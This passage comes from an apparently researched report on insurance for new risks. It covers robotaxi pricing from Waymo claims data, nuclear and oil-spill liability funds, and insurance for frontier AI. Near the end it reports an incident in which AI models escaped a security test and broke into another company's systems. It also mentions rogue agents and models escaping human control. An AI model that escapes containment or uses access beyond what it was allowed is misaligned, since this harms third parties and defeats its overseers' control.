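Evidence from ordinary accidents is better, though it has to be extrapolated. New Zealand law gives ACC 21 days to decide a straightforward claim and normally no more than four months to decide a complicated one. If ACC misses the deadline, the claim counts as accepted. A court could not decide a defective-product case that quickly. The Insurance Bureau of Canada says product claims take years longer than ordinary motor claims, which is plausible, but it offers no data and has an interest in the reform.

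The effect on cost is less clear. A fund that pays regardless of fault saves on lawyers and experts, but it also pays people who would have lost in court. Some US states require drivers' own insurers to cover their injuries, and RAND researchers found in 2010 that these systems had become more expensive than fault-based ones, largely because of medical bills. New Zealand controls such costs by fixing benefits in law and excluding pain and suffering, so part of its saving comes from paying victims less.

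Studies disagree about whether limiting injury lawsuits makes roads less safe. The legal scholar Craig Brown found in 1985 that New Zealand's abolition of these lawsuits had no apparent effect on how people drove. Studies of Québec found more accidents after its 1978 reform, but the province had also started charging good and bad drivers the same premium, which could explain the rise. In the United States, the economists Cohen and Dehejia linked limits on lawsuits to more road deaths, but Heaton and Helland later found no such effect.

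All of these studies concern drivers, who risk injury and prosecution if they drive dangerously. A software company's engineers are not in the car, so removing liability could reduce a manufacturer's care more than it reduced drivers' care, though regulators might make up the difference. No country has yet had enough self-driving cars under a no-fault scheme to find out.

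## Pricing self-driving cars from miles and claims

The insurer or public fund that pays first has to decide what to charge. For self-driving cars, most of the evidence comes from American robotaxis, especially those run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Robotaxi companies already forecast their revenue and costs by the mile, so mileage is a natural exposure base.

### From miles to a price

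*Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving* (Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues, 2023) sets out a pricing method for the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body. All five authors worked at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which has since closed. The method multiplies the expected number of claims by the average cost of a claim, and the paper applies it to an imaginary company that plans to drive 125 million miles in New York in a year.

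| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 125 million miles ÷ 100,000 miles per collision | 1,250 |
| Collisions for which the company is at least partly liable | 1,250 × 60% | 750 |
| Injury claims | 750 × 20% | 150 |
| Expected injury losses | 150 × $171,381 per claim | $25.7 million |
| Injury losses per mile | $25.7 million ÷ 125 million miles | $0.21 |

The example therefore assumes 1.2 injury claims per million miles. Each claim involves 1.58 injured people on average. In a third of the claims the company is fully liable, at $175,000 per person, and in the rest it pays half of $150,000:

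1.58 × (1/3 × $175,000 + 2/3 × 50% × $150,000) ≈ $171,000

The 21 cents pays only for injuries. Property damage, expenses and the charge for uncertainty come on top.

A new fleet has too few claims to give a reliable average cost, so Otuteye and colleagues start from the average cost of claims against ordinary commercial vehicles and adjust it. To adjust for speed, they multiply it by the square of the ratio of the fleet's average speed to that of commercial vehicles. If robotaxis average 20 miles per hour and commercial vehicles 25, the multiplier is (20/25)², or 64%. Other adjustments reflect the area, the hours of operation and the number of people in the car, since an empty robotaxi has no passengers to injure. They also adjust for the policy limit. Minimum cover for self-driving vehicles ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price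 Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Otuteye and colleagues also suggest separate collision rates for different places, because a dense city centre is likely to have more crashes per mile than a suburb.

In 100,000 simulations of the year, injury losses average $25.7 million, with a standard deviation of $3.5 million. For example, an insurer that added one standard deviation to its price to cover this uncertainty would charge about 3 cents more per mile.

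### Waymo's claims record

Waymo has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, to compare claims involving its cars with those involving human drivers. In their first study, Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims in 3.8 million driverless miles. The second covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For the human baseline, Waymo (2024) cites Swiss Re data from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

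The second study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that these percentages are based on nine property claims and two injury claims.

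The claim counts are small. A rough calculation that treats claims as independent gives a 95% range of about 77% to 95% for the reduction in property claims and 71% to 99% for the reduction in injury claims. Even the low ends are large improvements. However, the study was not independent of Waymo, since one of its authors, Tilia Gode, was the company's head of risk and insurance (Rogelberg, 2025, *Goldman Sachs predicts autonomous cars will slash insurance costs by 50%*).

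The 2024 study is out of date because Waymo has now driven more than ten times as many driverless miles in total as the study covered. The latest public figures count crashes instead of claims. Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and compares them with human driving on similar streets, excluding freeways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
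|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% range for that reduction, calculated as before, is roughly 85% to 99%. The second row is less certain than its large counts suggest, because the human figure for all injuries includes an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police.

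Insurers cannot use crash counts in place of claims to set prices. Waymo must report even trivial contact to federal regulators, and in 41% of its vehicle collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. Jang finds that reported crashes outnumber liability claims by roughly ten to one.

### What a record without deaths can prove

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet may drive a long way without one. Suppose the true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the one at which:

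e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

If no events occur in *n* miles, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/*n*. The first Swiss Re study found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, so the limit was about 0.8 claims per million miles. The second study implies a human rate of about one claim per million miles, so the first result showed only that Waymo was probably somewhat better than human drivers.

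For deaths the distances are much longer. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, a figure that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, uses to put Waymo's mileage in perspective. About 41,000 people died on American roads that year, or 1.28 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet must drive this far without a death:

3 ÷ (1.28 per 100 million miles) ≈ 234 million miles

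A single death raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n* and the required distance to about 370 million miles. Waymo has driven more than the distance required if there are no deaths, but less than 370 million miles. Its page combines deaths with serious injuries, so the table above does not show which distance applies.

If robotaxis drove 271 million miles without a death, the upper limit on their death rate would still be 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly below the national average. Showing that they cut deaths by 80% would take about 1.2 billion miles without a death. The comparison with the national average is also rough, because that average includes rural roads and freeways, where people drive faster.

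### How many claims an insurer needs

An insurer has to know more than whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. It needs a claim rate precise enough to set a price. Actuaries traditionally trust past claim frequency fully if the number of claims has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its expected value. If claims are independent and μ of them are expected, the standard deviation is √μ. In a normal distribution, 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so:

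0.05μ = 1.645√μ

μ = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

The distance needed to collect 1,082 claims depends on how often claims happen. The times in the last column are based on Waymo's 2026 statement that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week.

| Claims counted | Claims per million miles | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury claims in the New York example | 1.2 | 0.9 billion | 4 years |
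| All Waymo claims in the 2024 study | 0.43 | 2.5 billion | 12 years |
| Waymo injury claims in the 2024 study | 0.08 | 13.7 billion | 66 years |

The safer the fleet, the longer it takes to establish its claim rate. Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). That growth will help, but even if mileage grew in proportion, Waymo would need 13 years to accumulate 1,082 injury claims.

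The 1,082-claim standard also ignores variation in the cost of claims. Otuteye and colleagues prefer a formula that includes this variation, and cite an example in which the requirement rises to 4,713 claims.

An insurer with fewer than the standard 1,082 claims can still give them partial weight, equal to the square root of their share of that number, and rely on other data for the rest. The 11 claims in the 2024 study would get a weight of √(11/1,082), or about 10%. They are enough to show that Waymo had far fewer claims than human drivers, but too few to show whether the right price is 5 cents a mile or 8.

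### Why past miles go out of date

All these calculations assume that the driver stays the same. Human driving habits change slowly, so an insurer can learn from five-year-old claims, but a software update can change overnight how every car in a fleet drives. Jang calls each release a discontinuous change in the insured risk.

Otuteye and colleagues therefore discount old claims. They multiply the weight by e^(−*bt*), where *t* is the time in years between the middle of the period when the claims arose and the middle of the period being priced, and *b* reflects how fast the software is improving. The imaginary New York company has 200 past injury claims, which cost 15 cents a mile. The weight on that record is:

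√(200/4,713) × e^(−0.2 × 1.75) ≈ 14.5%

The forecast of 21 cents gets the other 85.5% of the weight, so the blended figure is about 20 cents and the company's own claims barely affect the price.

Because of this discount, an insurer cannot fix the shortage of data by waiting. Suppose it spends 12 years collecting 1,082 claims and then prices the thirteenth year. The midpoint of its record is then 6.5 years old, so with *b* at 0.2 the weight on its claims falls from 100% to 27%. The insurer can get a record that is both large and recent only if the cars drive more miles in a short time.

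The formula also uses time as a stand-in for software changes. A fleet's past record would lose as much weight over a year with no updates as over a year in which its whole driving system was replaced. Insurers could weight the record better if they knew which software version drove each mile, but public data rarely show this. In Jang's data, about 99% of Waymo's crashes have the same version label, although the company probably made many smaller changes under that label.

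### One driver, many cars

The New York simulation treats losses as independent. Otuteye and colleagues admit this assumption is vulnerable because, in principle, the whole fleet has only one driver.

Recent events support their concern. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis for a software fix to keep them out of construction zones, after regulators cited 13 cases in two cities. In November California barred the company from its freeways (Carlson and Lung, 2026, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*). The incidents regulators cited included one in which three robotaxis drove into a construction zone on the same closed stretch of road. Waymo said the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, darkened traffic lights and crowds of pedestrians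 overloaded Waymo's software, and the stalled cars caused gridlock, according to *Actuarial Review*, the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine.

None of these faults appears to have caused many insurance claims, but one that did could raise the price. Suppose the New York fleet has a 2% chance each year of a bad update that causes 300 extra injury claims before anyone fixes it. At $171,381 each, those claims would cost about $51 million. The expected loss rises by only $1 million, or less than a cent a mile. But the standard deviation rises from $3.5 million to about $8 million, so the charge for uncertainty more than doubles. An insurer could learn almost nothing about that 2% chance from years of ordinary claims data.

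### From one city to the next

A fleet's crash record in one city also poorly predicts its record in another. Jang compared 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026 with about 116 million miles of driving. The rate ranged from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.15 in Austin.

The ranking depends on what counts as a crash. On Waymo's safety page, Austin has the lowest rate of injury crashes of the five cities listed. Jang's mileage estimates may explain part of the difference. Jang had to estimate each city's miles from its share of Waymo's total up to December 2025, and Austin's total roughly doubled in the next six months, so the estimate probably understates Austin's miles and overstates its crash rate. An insurer that relied on public data could make the same mistake.

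Using a standard actuarial formula, Jang gives Phoenix's own record a weight of 46% and Austin's 12%, with the remaining weight on the four-city average. For a city where Waymo has no record, a more elaborate model draws most on data from places with similar roads, traffic and pedestrians. Its forecast for Miami has a 95% range of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, about a 250-fold difference. The middle estimate, 0.68, is also doubtful because it is less than a quarter of the lowest rate in the four cities. It appears to leave out the effect of the software version involved in nearly all the crashes.

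### How insurers respond

Some insurers already charge less for self-driven miles. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began cutting its per-mile rate by about half when Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is on, starting in Arizona (Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026)). The system still needs a driver to supervise it. Tesla gives Lemonade vehicle data that distinguish miles driven with the system on from miles driven by a person. British insurers still have no general right to see such data. Lemonade expects to cut rates further as Tesla releases updates, according to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026). This assumes that each update will make the cars safer, though an insurer can raise its rates later if one does not.

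NAMIC, which represents American mutual insurers, says the industry needs credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before it can price automated miles differently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, considers Waymo's crash data promising but narrow (Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

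An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warns that in American courts, fewer injuries may not mean lower losses if each claim costs more. In 2025 a Florida jury returned a nine-figure verdict against Tesla, mostly in punitive damages, over a crash involving its older Autopilot system. A $100 million verdict against the imaginary New York company would cost 80 cents for every mile it drove that year, about four times its expected injury losses.

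Waymo has an insurance agreement with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, for its European launch. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that the agreement covers motor fleet insurance, product liability, claims handling and safety research. Combining fleet and product liability cover could avoid some of the recovery disputes that British insurers expect, because the same insurer may cover both the car's operator and the company that made its software. It would also leave that insurer more exposed to a fault across the whole fleet, unless it passed part of the risk to reinsurers.

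## Nuclear accidents and oil spills as cases of rare, very large losses

Robotaxi insurers can learn from hundreds of crashes a year, but insurers of nuclear power stations have almost no accidents to count, and a single one could cost tens of billions of dollars. When the United States began licensing commercial reactors, electricity companies largely refused to build them because they could not find affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. It combines private insurance with a pool that reactor owners pay into only after a large accident, and it limits what they can owe.

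Congress chose a different design for oil spills. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund collects a tax in advance, pays for damage when the polluter does not, and then tries to recover the money.

### Three layers of nuclear cover

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for an accident at a large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
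|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

Many accounts still put the retrospective premiums at about $13 billion, the total before an inflation adjustment in 2023.

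A retrospective premium is a payment that members of a pool owe only after a large loss. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the rest:

$9.5 billion ÷ 95 = $100 million per reactor

The company whose reactor failed pays the same $100 million as a company on the other side of the country. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting these payments would take just over four years, and collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six. The annual limit protects owners from sudden ruin, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it could also delay payments to victims.

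If the damage exceeds $16.3 billion, Congress must consider further compensation under special procedures. The Act doesn't specify where the money would come from, so either taxpayers or victims would bear the excess.

Small reactors contribute less to the pool. A plant made up of six 120-megawatt units counts as one reactor, so its owner would owe at most $166 million instead of almost $1 billion. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not belong to the pool. The owner of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay any further claims, up to a total of $560 million.

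### Who is liable for a nuclear accident

Price-Anderson channels liability for nuclear accidents to reactor owners, who must assume responsibility for all damages that courts award to the public. A family whose house is contaminated therefore doesn't have to find out whether the operator, the builder or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. It cannot claim on its home insurance, because every American property and liability policy outside the Price-Anderson system excludes nuclear accidents.

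Channelling alone does not remove the need to prove fault. Operators must waive most of their legal defences, including the argument that they took reasonable care, only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which involves a severe release of radiation. After a smaller accident, victims rely on ordinary law and may have to prove negligence. The federal regulator decided in 1980 that even the accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify.

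### How insurers inspect and rate plants

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the first layer. It employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants it covers. The inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. According to Trout, these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, so they seem to reflect real differences in plant safety.

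The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. As a rough illustration, suppose every serious accident used up the whole $500 million and the premium covered nothing else. The price would then imply one accident in about 450 reactor-years, meaning years of running one reactor:

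$500 million ÷ $1.1 million ≈ 455

Researchers who analysed premiums in 1981 found that insurers were setting prices as if a reactor core would be seriously damaged about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual accidents in which the insurers' figure proved more accurate.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants insurers to price a risk with hardly any claims data. But American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, while a rate of one per 400 reactor-years would have meant about ten. Plants have probably become safer. Premiums also include a charge for uncertainty, so they overstate the accident rate that insurers expect.

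Private insurers have kept their own exposure small. After inflation, the most that American Nuclear Insurers will cover has hardly grown since 1957.

A separate insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. It is a mutual, meaning that the firms it insures own it. After Three Mile Island, regulators began requiring each site to carry insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The minimum is currently $1.06 billion, and the mutual is the only company that sells this cover. Its members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how a utility's two top executives once ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the company's board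 and the regulator, which led to both executives being dismissed.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced cash to evacuated families for living expenses and asked them to return any money they did not spend. People sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

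In effect the insurers paid first, since people could get money for a hotel room without proving why the reactor had failed. Disputed claims took much longer. The insurers settled a class action that residents brought over their economic losses, and the last lawsuits ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total at about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million that private insurers had available. No American accident has exhausted the first layer, so reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium.

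In the Fukushima disaster of 2011, three reactors released radiation at the same time, and the damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. The American limit of $16.3 billion for one accident would cover about 18% of that. The Congressional Research Service calculates a higher limit of $47.8 billion for a similar disaster in the United States, because each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. That would still cover only about half of the damage. In Japan, the government had to provide money.

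The American limit also assumes that every owner can pay. After a disaster, regulators might shut down other reactors for safety checks, and their owners would then owe retrospective premiums just as they lost income. Once payments pass about $2.3 billion, or 15% of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for deciding which claims come first.

### How the oil spill fund pays and recovers

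Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986 but did not fund it until after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the owner or operator of a leaking ship or facility is strictly liable for the clean-up and for a wide range of damage. The Act covers purely financial losses, which the British scheme for self-driving cars does not, so the owner of a fishing boat can claim for a lost season.

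The fund can pay for government clean-up work immediately. Private claimants must normally seek payment from the polluter first. If the polluter rejects a claim or does not settle it within 90 days, the claimant can apply to the fund, which pays and then bills the polluter. The fund also pays if nobody can identify the source of the oil, or if the damage exceeds the polluter's liability limit.

The limit on a polluter's liability depends on the type of ship or facility. For an offshore well in 2010, it was $75 million for damage to others, and liability for clean-up costs was unlimited. The limit does not apply if the polluter was grossly negligent or if breaking a federal safety rule caused the spill.

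The fund's main income has been a tax on each barrel of crude oil and imported petroleum products, which Congress has repeatedly allowed to lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the tax began at 5 cents in 1990, stopped at the end of 1994, returned in 2006 and later rose to 9 cents. After another gap in 2019, it expired again on 31 December 2025, as the IRS, the federal tax authority, confirmed. The campaign group PEER's *Trump Congress Gifted Big Oil Multimillion Dollar Stocking Stuffer* puts the revenue at about $500 million a year.

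The lapse did not leave the fund short of money. It held $9.6 billion in late 2024, and its interest alone exceeded its annual spending. But it can pay at most $1.5 billion for any one spill, which stops a single disaster from emptying it. Congress raised that limit from $1 billion in late 2022.

Its record of recovery is poor. The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Coast Guard National Pollution Funds Center* (2015) examined three years of payments, excluding the exceptional Deepwater Horizon spill.

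| Fiscal years 2011 to 2013 | Amount | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out by the fund | More than $360 million | 100% |
| Billed to polluters | $272 million | About 75% |
| Collected from polluters | $39 million | About 11% |

The auditors found that the fund could not bill polluters for many of its larger payments. Some polluters had reached their liability limits, some spills had no known source, and in other cases officials could not prove every element of liability.

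Companies that can pay often do so directly, which leaves the fund with the difficult cases, so these figures don't mean that polluters usually avoid paying. Still, the fund recovered little even though polluters are strictly liable. A British motor insurer would usually be claiming against a manufacturer that can afford to pay, but it would first have to prove negligence or a defect.

### Deepwater Horizon

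In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. The spill cost BP and the other companies responsible about $67 billion in 2018 dollars. At $500 million a year, the oil tax would take 134 years to raise that much.

The fund survived because BP paid, compensating people well beyond its $75 million liability limit and setting up a $20 billion trust for claims and other costs. The fund mainly advanced money to government agencies and then billed BP. By October 2010 it had billed $581 million and recovered $518 million, or 89%, according to the Government Accountability Office.

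Even so, the fund came close to having to stop paying. Its limit of $1 billion per spill counted all spending, including money that BP had already repaid. By March 2011 the costs had reached $630 million, and the Government Accountability Office warned that agencies might have to find other sources of money. A limit on net spending would have protected the fund just as well without this problem.

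The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* considers what would have happened if BP had refused to pay. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund could have spent only $1 billion on a disaster that cost many times more. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt, leaving taxpayers or victims to bear the remaining losses. One option the report raises is an industry-financed fund like the one for nuclear power.

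### How the two schemes compare

| | Price-Anderson | Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cash for evacuees almost at once; more than six years to collect the full pool | Clean-up money at once; claimants can turn to the fund after 90 days |
| Adequacy | Up to $16.3 billion per accident | Up to $1.5 billion per spill, plus whatever the polluter pays |
| Incentive to take care | Inspections and rated premiums; all owners share a large loss | The polluter is strictly liable, but the tax ignores safety |
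| Who bears the excess | Taxpayers or victims, as Congress decides | The polluter if it can and must pay; otherwise taxpayers or victims |

Price-Anderson is a more reliable source of money for a very large loss, because it doesn't depend on one company's wealth. The oil scheme did better in 2010 only because the polluter was rich enough to pay $67 billion.

The schemes differ most in how they affect safety. Trout argues that national funds fed by a flat tax create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, citing the oil spill fund as an example. The tax was 9 cents a barrel regardless of how carefully companies handled the oil, so a better safety record did not reduce it. He thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

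The criticism is fair for the tax but less so for the whole scheme. The polluter still has to pay up to its limit, and without any limit if it was grossly negligent, so a large oil company has good reason to be careful. The moral hazard is worse for companies with few assets, which might never repay the fund. The law reduces this problem, but does not remove it, by requiring ships and offshore facilities to prove that they have insurance or other resources. In 2010 even the riskiest offshore facilities had to show only $150 million.

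The best evidence against flat funding comes from underground fuel tanks. In a 2011 article that Trout cites, the economists Yin, Kunreuther and White found that costly leaks fell by more than 20% after one American state closed its clean-up fund and tank owners turned to private insurers, which charged according to risk. Leaks from fuel tanks are far more common than major oil spills, so insurers have more past claims to learn from.

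Trout thinks mutuals are the best at reducing losses. A mutual's members own it, so they keep the savings when accidents fall and have less reason to hide problems from it. They can also pressure a careless member whose accident would cost them all money. Trout reports that nearly all the well-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer involve mutuals.

The nuclear evidence for this is suggestive but hard to interpret. The industry's mutual covers the plants, whereas a company with outside shareholders insures the public's claims. Regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is difficult to tell how much the insurers contributed. The retrospective premiums work somewhat like a mutual, because every owner loses money if one plant fails. But everyone's share is the same, so in the $10 billion example the owner of the failed reactor pays only about 1% of the public's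 losses. Losing the reactor itself probably gives the owner a stronger reason to run it safely.

### Is Price-Anderson a subsidy?

Critics say that Price-Anderson subsidises nuclear power, because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Nuclear electricity then looks cheaper than it is, which distorts the choice between energy sources. Supporters reply that the act gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Both sides have a point, since taxpayers have paid little so far but bear a large risk.

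The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose the worst accident would cause $100 billion of damage, so that $83.7 billion lies above the limit. The yearly value of the protection for each reactor would be:

| Chance of such an accident per reactor-year | Value of the protection per reactor |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $837,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million |

The first figure is less than the $1.1 million premium, and the second is almost eight times as much.

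Trout also defends a limit on the grounds that bankruptcy already limits what a judgment-proof company pays. If the law sets a limit above that amount and makes the company insure up to it, victims are better off than they would be under unlimited liability without insurance. This is a good argument for compulsory insurance, but taxpayers may still have to pay for losses above the limit.

### Trout's case for treating AI like nuclear power

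In the same 2024 paper, Trout proposes a similar regime for frontier AI developers. It would cover what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the cost of the damage, the type of technical failure, the use of biological or other weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure. For these events the developer's liability would have three features:

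- **Strict.** Trout favours strict liability because he thinks developers can usually prevent such disasters most cheaply.
- **Exclusive.** Only the developer would owe compensation. This would reduce litigation and let insurers commit more money, because one accident could not produce claims under several companies' policies.
- **Limited.** A ceiling would keep premiums affordable. Trout suggests that liability much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, only less active.

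Developers would have to buy insurance, partly because they could not pay for the worst disasters themselves. Another reason is the winner's curse, in which the company that most underestimates the danger is likely to move fastest and win the market. A premium set by someone else would make that company face some of the cost in advance. Trout expects insurers to study how disasters could happen, inspect developers and press for stricter rules. He sees insurance as an addition to regulation, with the government covering risks that insurers cannot.

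Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some ways that matter to insurers. There are few frontier developers, so an insurer could examine each one closely, as nuclear insurers do. Past claims are a poor guide to either risk, so insurers have to study what could cause a loss. AI companies also share a reputation, and one developer's disaster could bring tighter rules for all of them. That would give developers a reason to watch each other if they formed a mutual, as Trout has since proposed.

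The money is harder to copy. Nuclear power has 95 reactors to share a loss, while frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Suppose a law set the limit at $200 billion and insurers provided $20 billion, Trout's estimate of the most that one company can buy. Five developers would have to raise the rest:

$180 billion ÷ 5 = $36 billion each

That is more than 200 times the retrospective premium for a reactor. A lower limit would be easier to fund but would leave the government to cover more of the loss. Private insurers' nuclear cover has grown little since 1957, which gives no reason to expect that they would gradually fill the gap.

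Exclusive liability may also suit AI less well. A reactor's operator controls its safety, but an AI developer often sells a model that other companies deploy. If a power company switched off a model's safeguards and caused a blackout, the developer would pay and the power company would owe nothing. Trout responds that deployers have less influence over safety as models become more autonomous. That seems right when a model escapes human control, but not when a deployer ignores clear warnings.

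Identifying the responsible developer could be difficult. Investigators can trace a radiation leak to a plant, but criminals planning a biological attack might use several AI models and delete the records. Trout accepts that insurers struggle to improve safety when nobody can trace the cause of harm, and that they find deliberate misuse especially hard to prevent.

Inspection may also be less reliable for AI, because models change too quickly for engineers to study the same one for decades, as they can with a nuclear reactor. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters reasonably well if they know what kind to expect, such as a meltdown. They priced terrorism badly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they had not foreseen. Commercial policies until then typically covered terrorism at no extra charge.

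## Insurance for frontier AI today and proposals for sharing catastrophic losses

Many businesses have liability, professional and cyber policies that were mostly written before generative AI spread and do not mention it. These policies generally cover AI losses by default, at no extra charge, much as business policies covered terrorism before 2001. The industry calls this silent cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the American think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The report recommends licensed AI auditors, and its sponsor, Fathom, is a nonprofit that promotes them.

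Insurers have not priced this exposure because they know little about it. A 2025 survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, found that underwriters collect little information about how customers use AI. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents.

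Customers cannot rely on silent cover either, meaning policies that do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that such policies could lead to disputed claims. Whether a claim is covered can depend on how the policy defines "user". In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security chiefs who studied the incident advised firms to check that definition in their cyber policies. If a policy defines a user as an employee or a contractor, it may not cover damage by a rogue agent. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to strengthen the defences of the wider AI community, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

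### Insurers start to exclude AI

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts wording that much of the industry uses, made three standard exclusions for generative AI available to American insurers. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI losses, and regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to a news report that CSIS cites.

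The insurer AIG obtained permission to exclude AI risks but said it had no current plans to do so. Other exclusions are already in use. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes them spreading through general and professional liability policies. The Insurance Services Office is also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

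Some AI exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a shopper slips on a wet floor and her lawyer alleges, among other things, that AI scheduling software left the shop short of cleaners. The insurer could refuse the whole claim, even if the software had nothing to do with the fall. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

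One widely used measure probably exaggerates the coverage gap. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight types of business policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But businesses buy different policies for different risks. For example, a general liability policy isn't meant to cover a data breach, but a cyber policy may still do so. Ordinary liability policies can still cover most injuries and physical property damage caused by faulty AI.

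The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber risk. They may be right about businesses in the long run, but people harmed by AI in the meantime may go uncompensated. If a small clinic's AI tool injures a patient and the clinic's policy excludes AI, the clinic may not have enough money to pay the damages.

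### The first policies written for AI

A few insurers now sell cover that names AI explicitly.

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Limit or condition |
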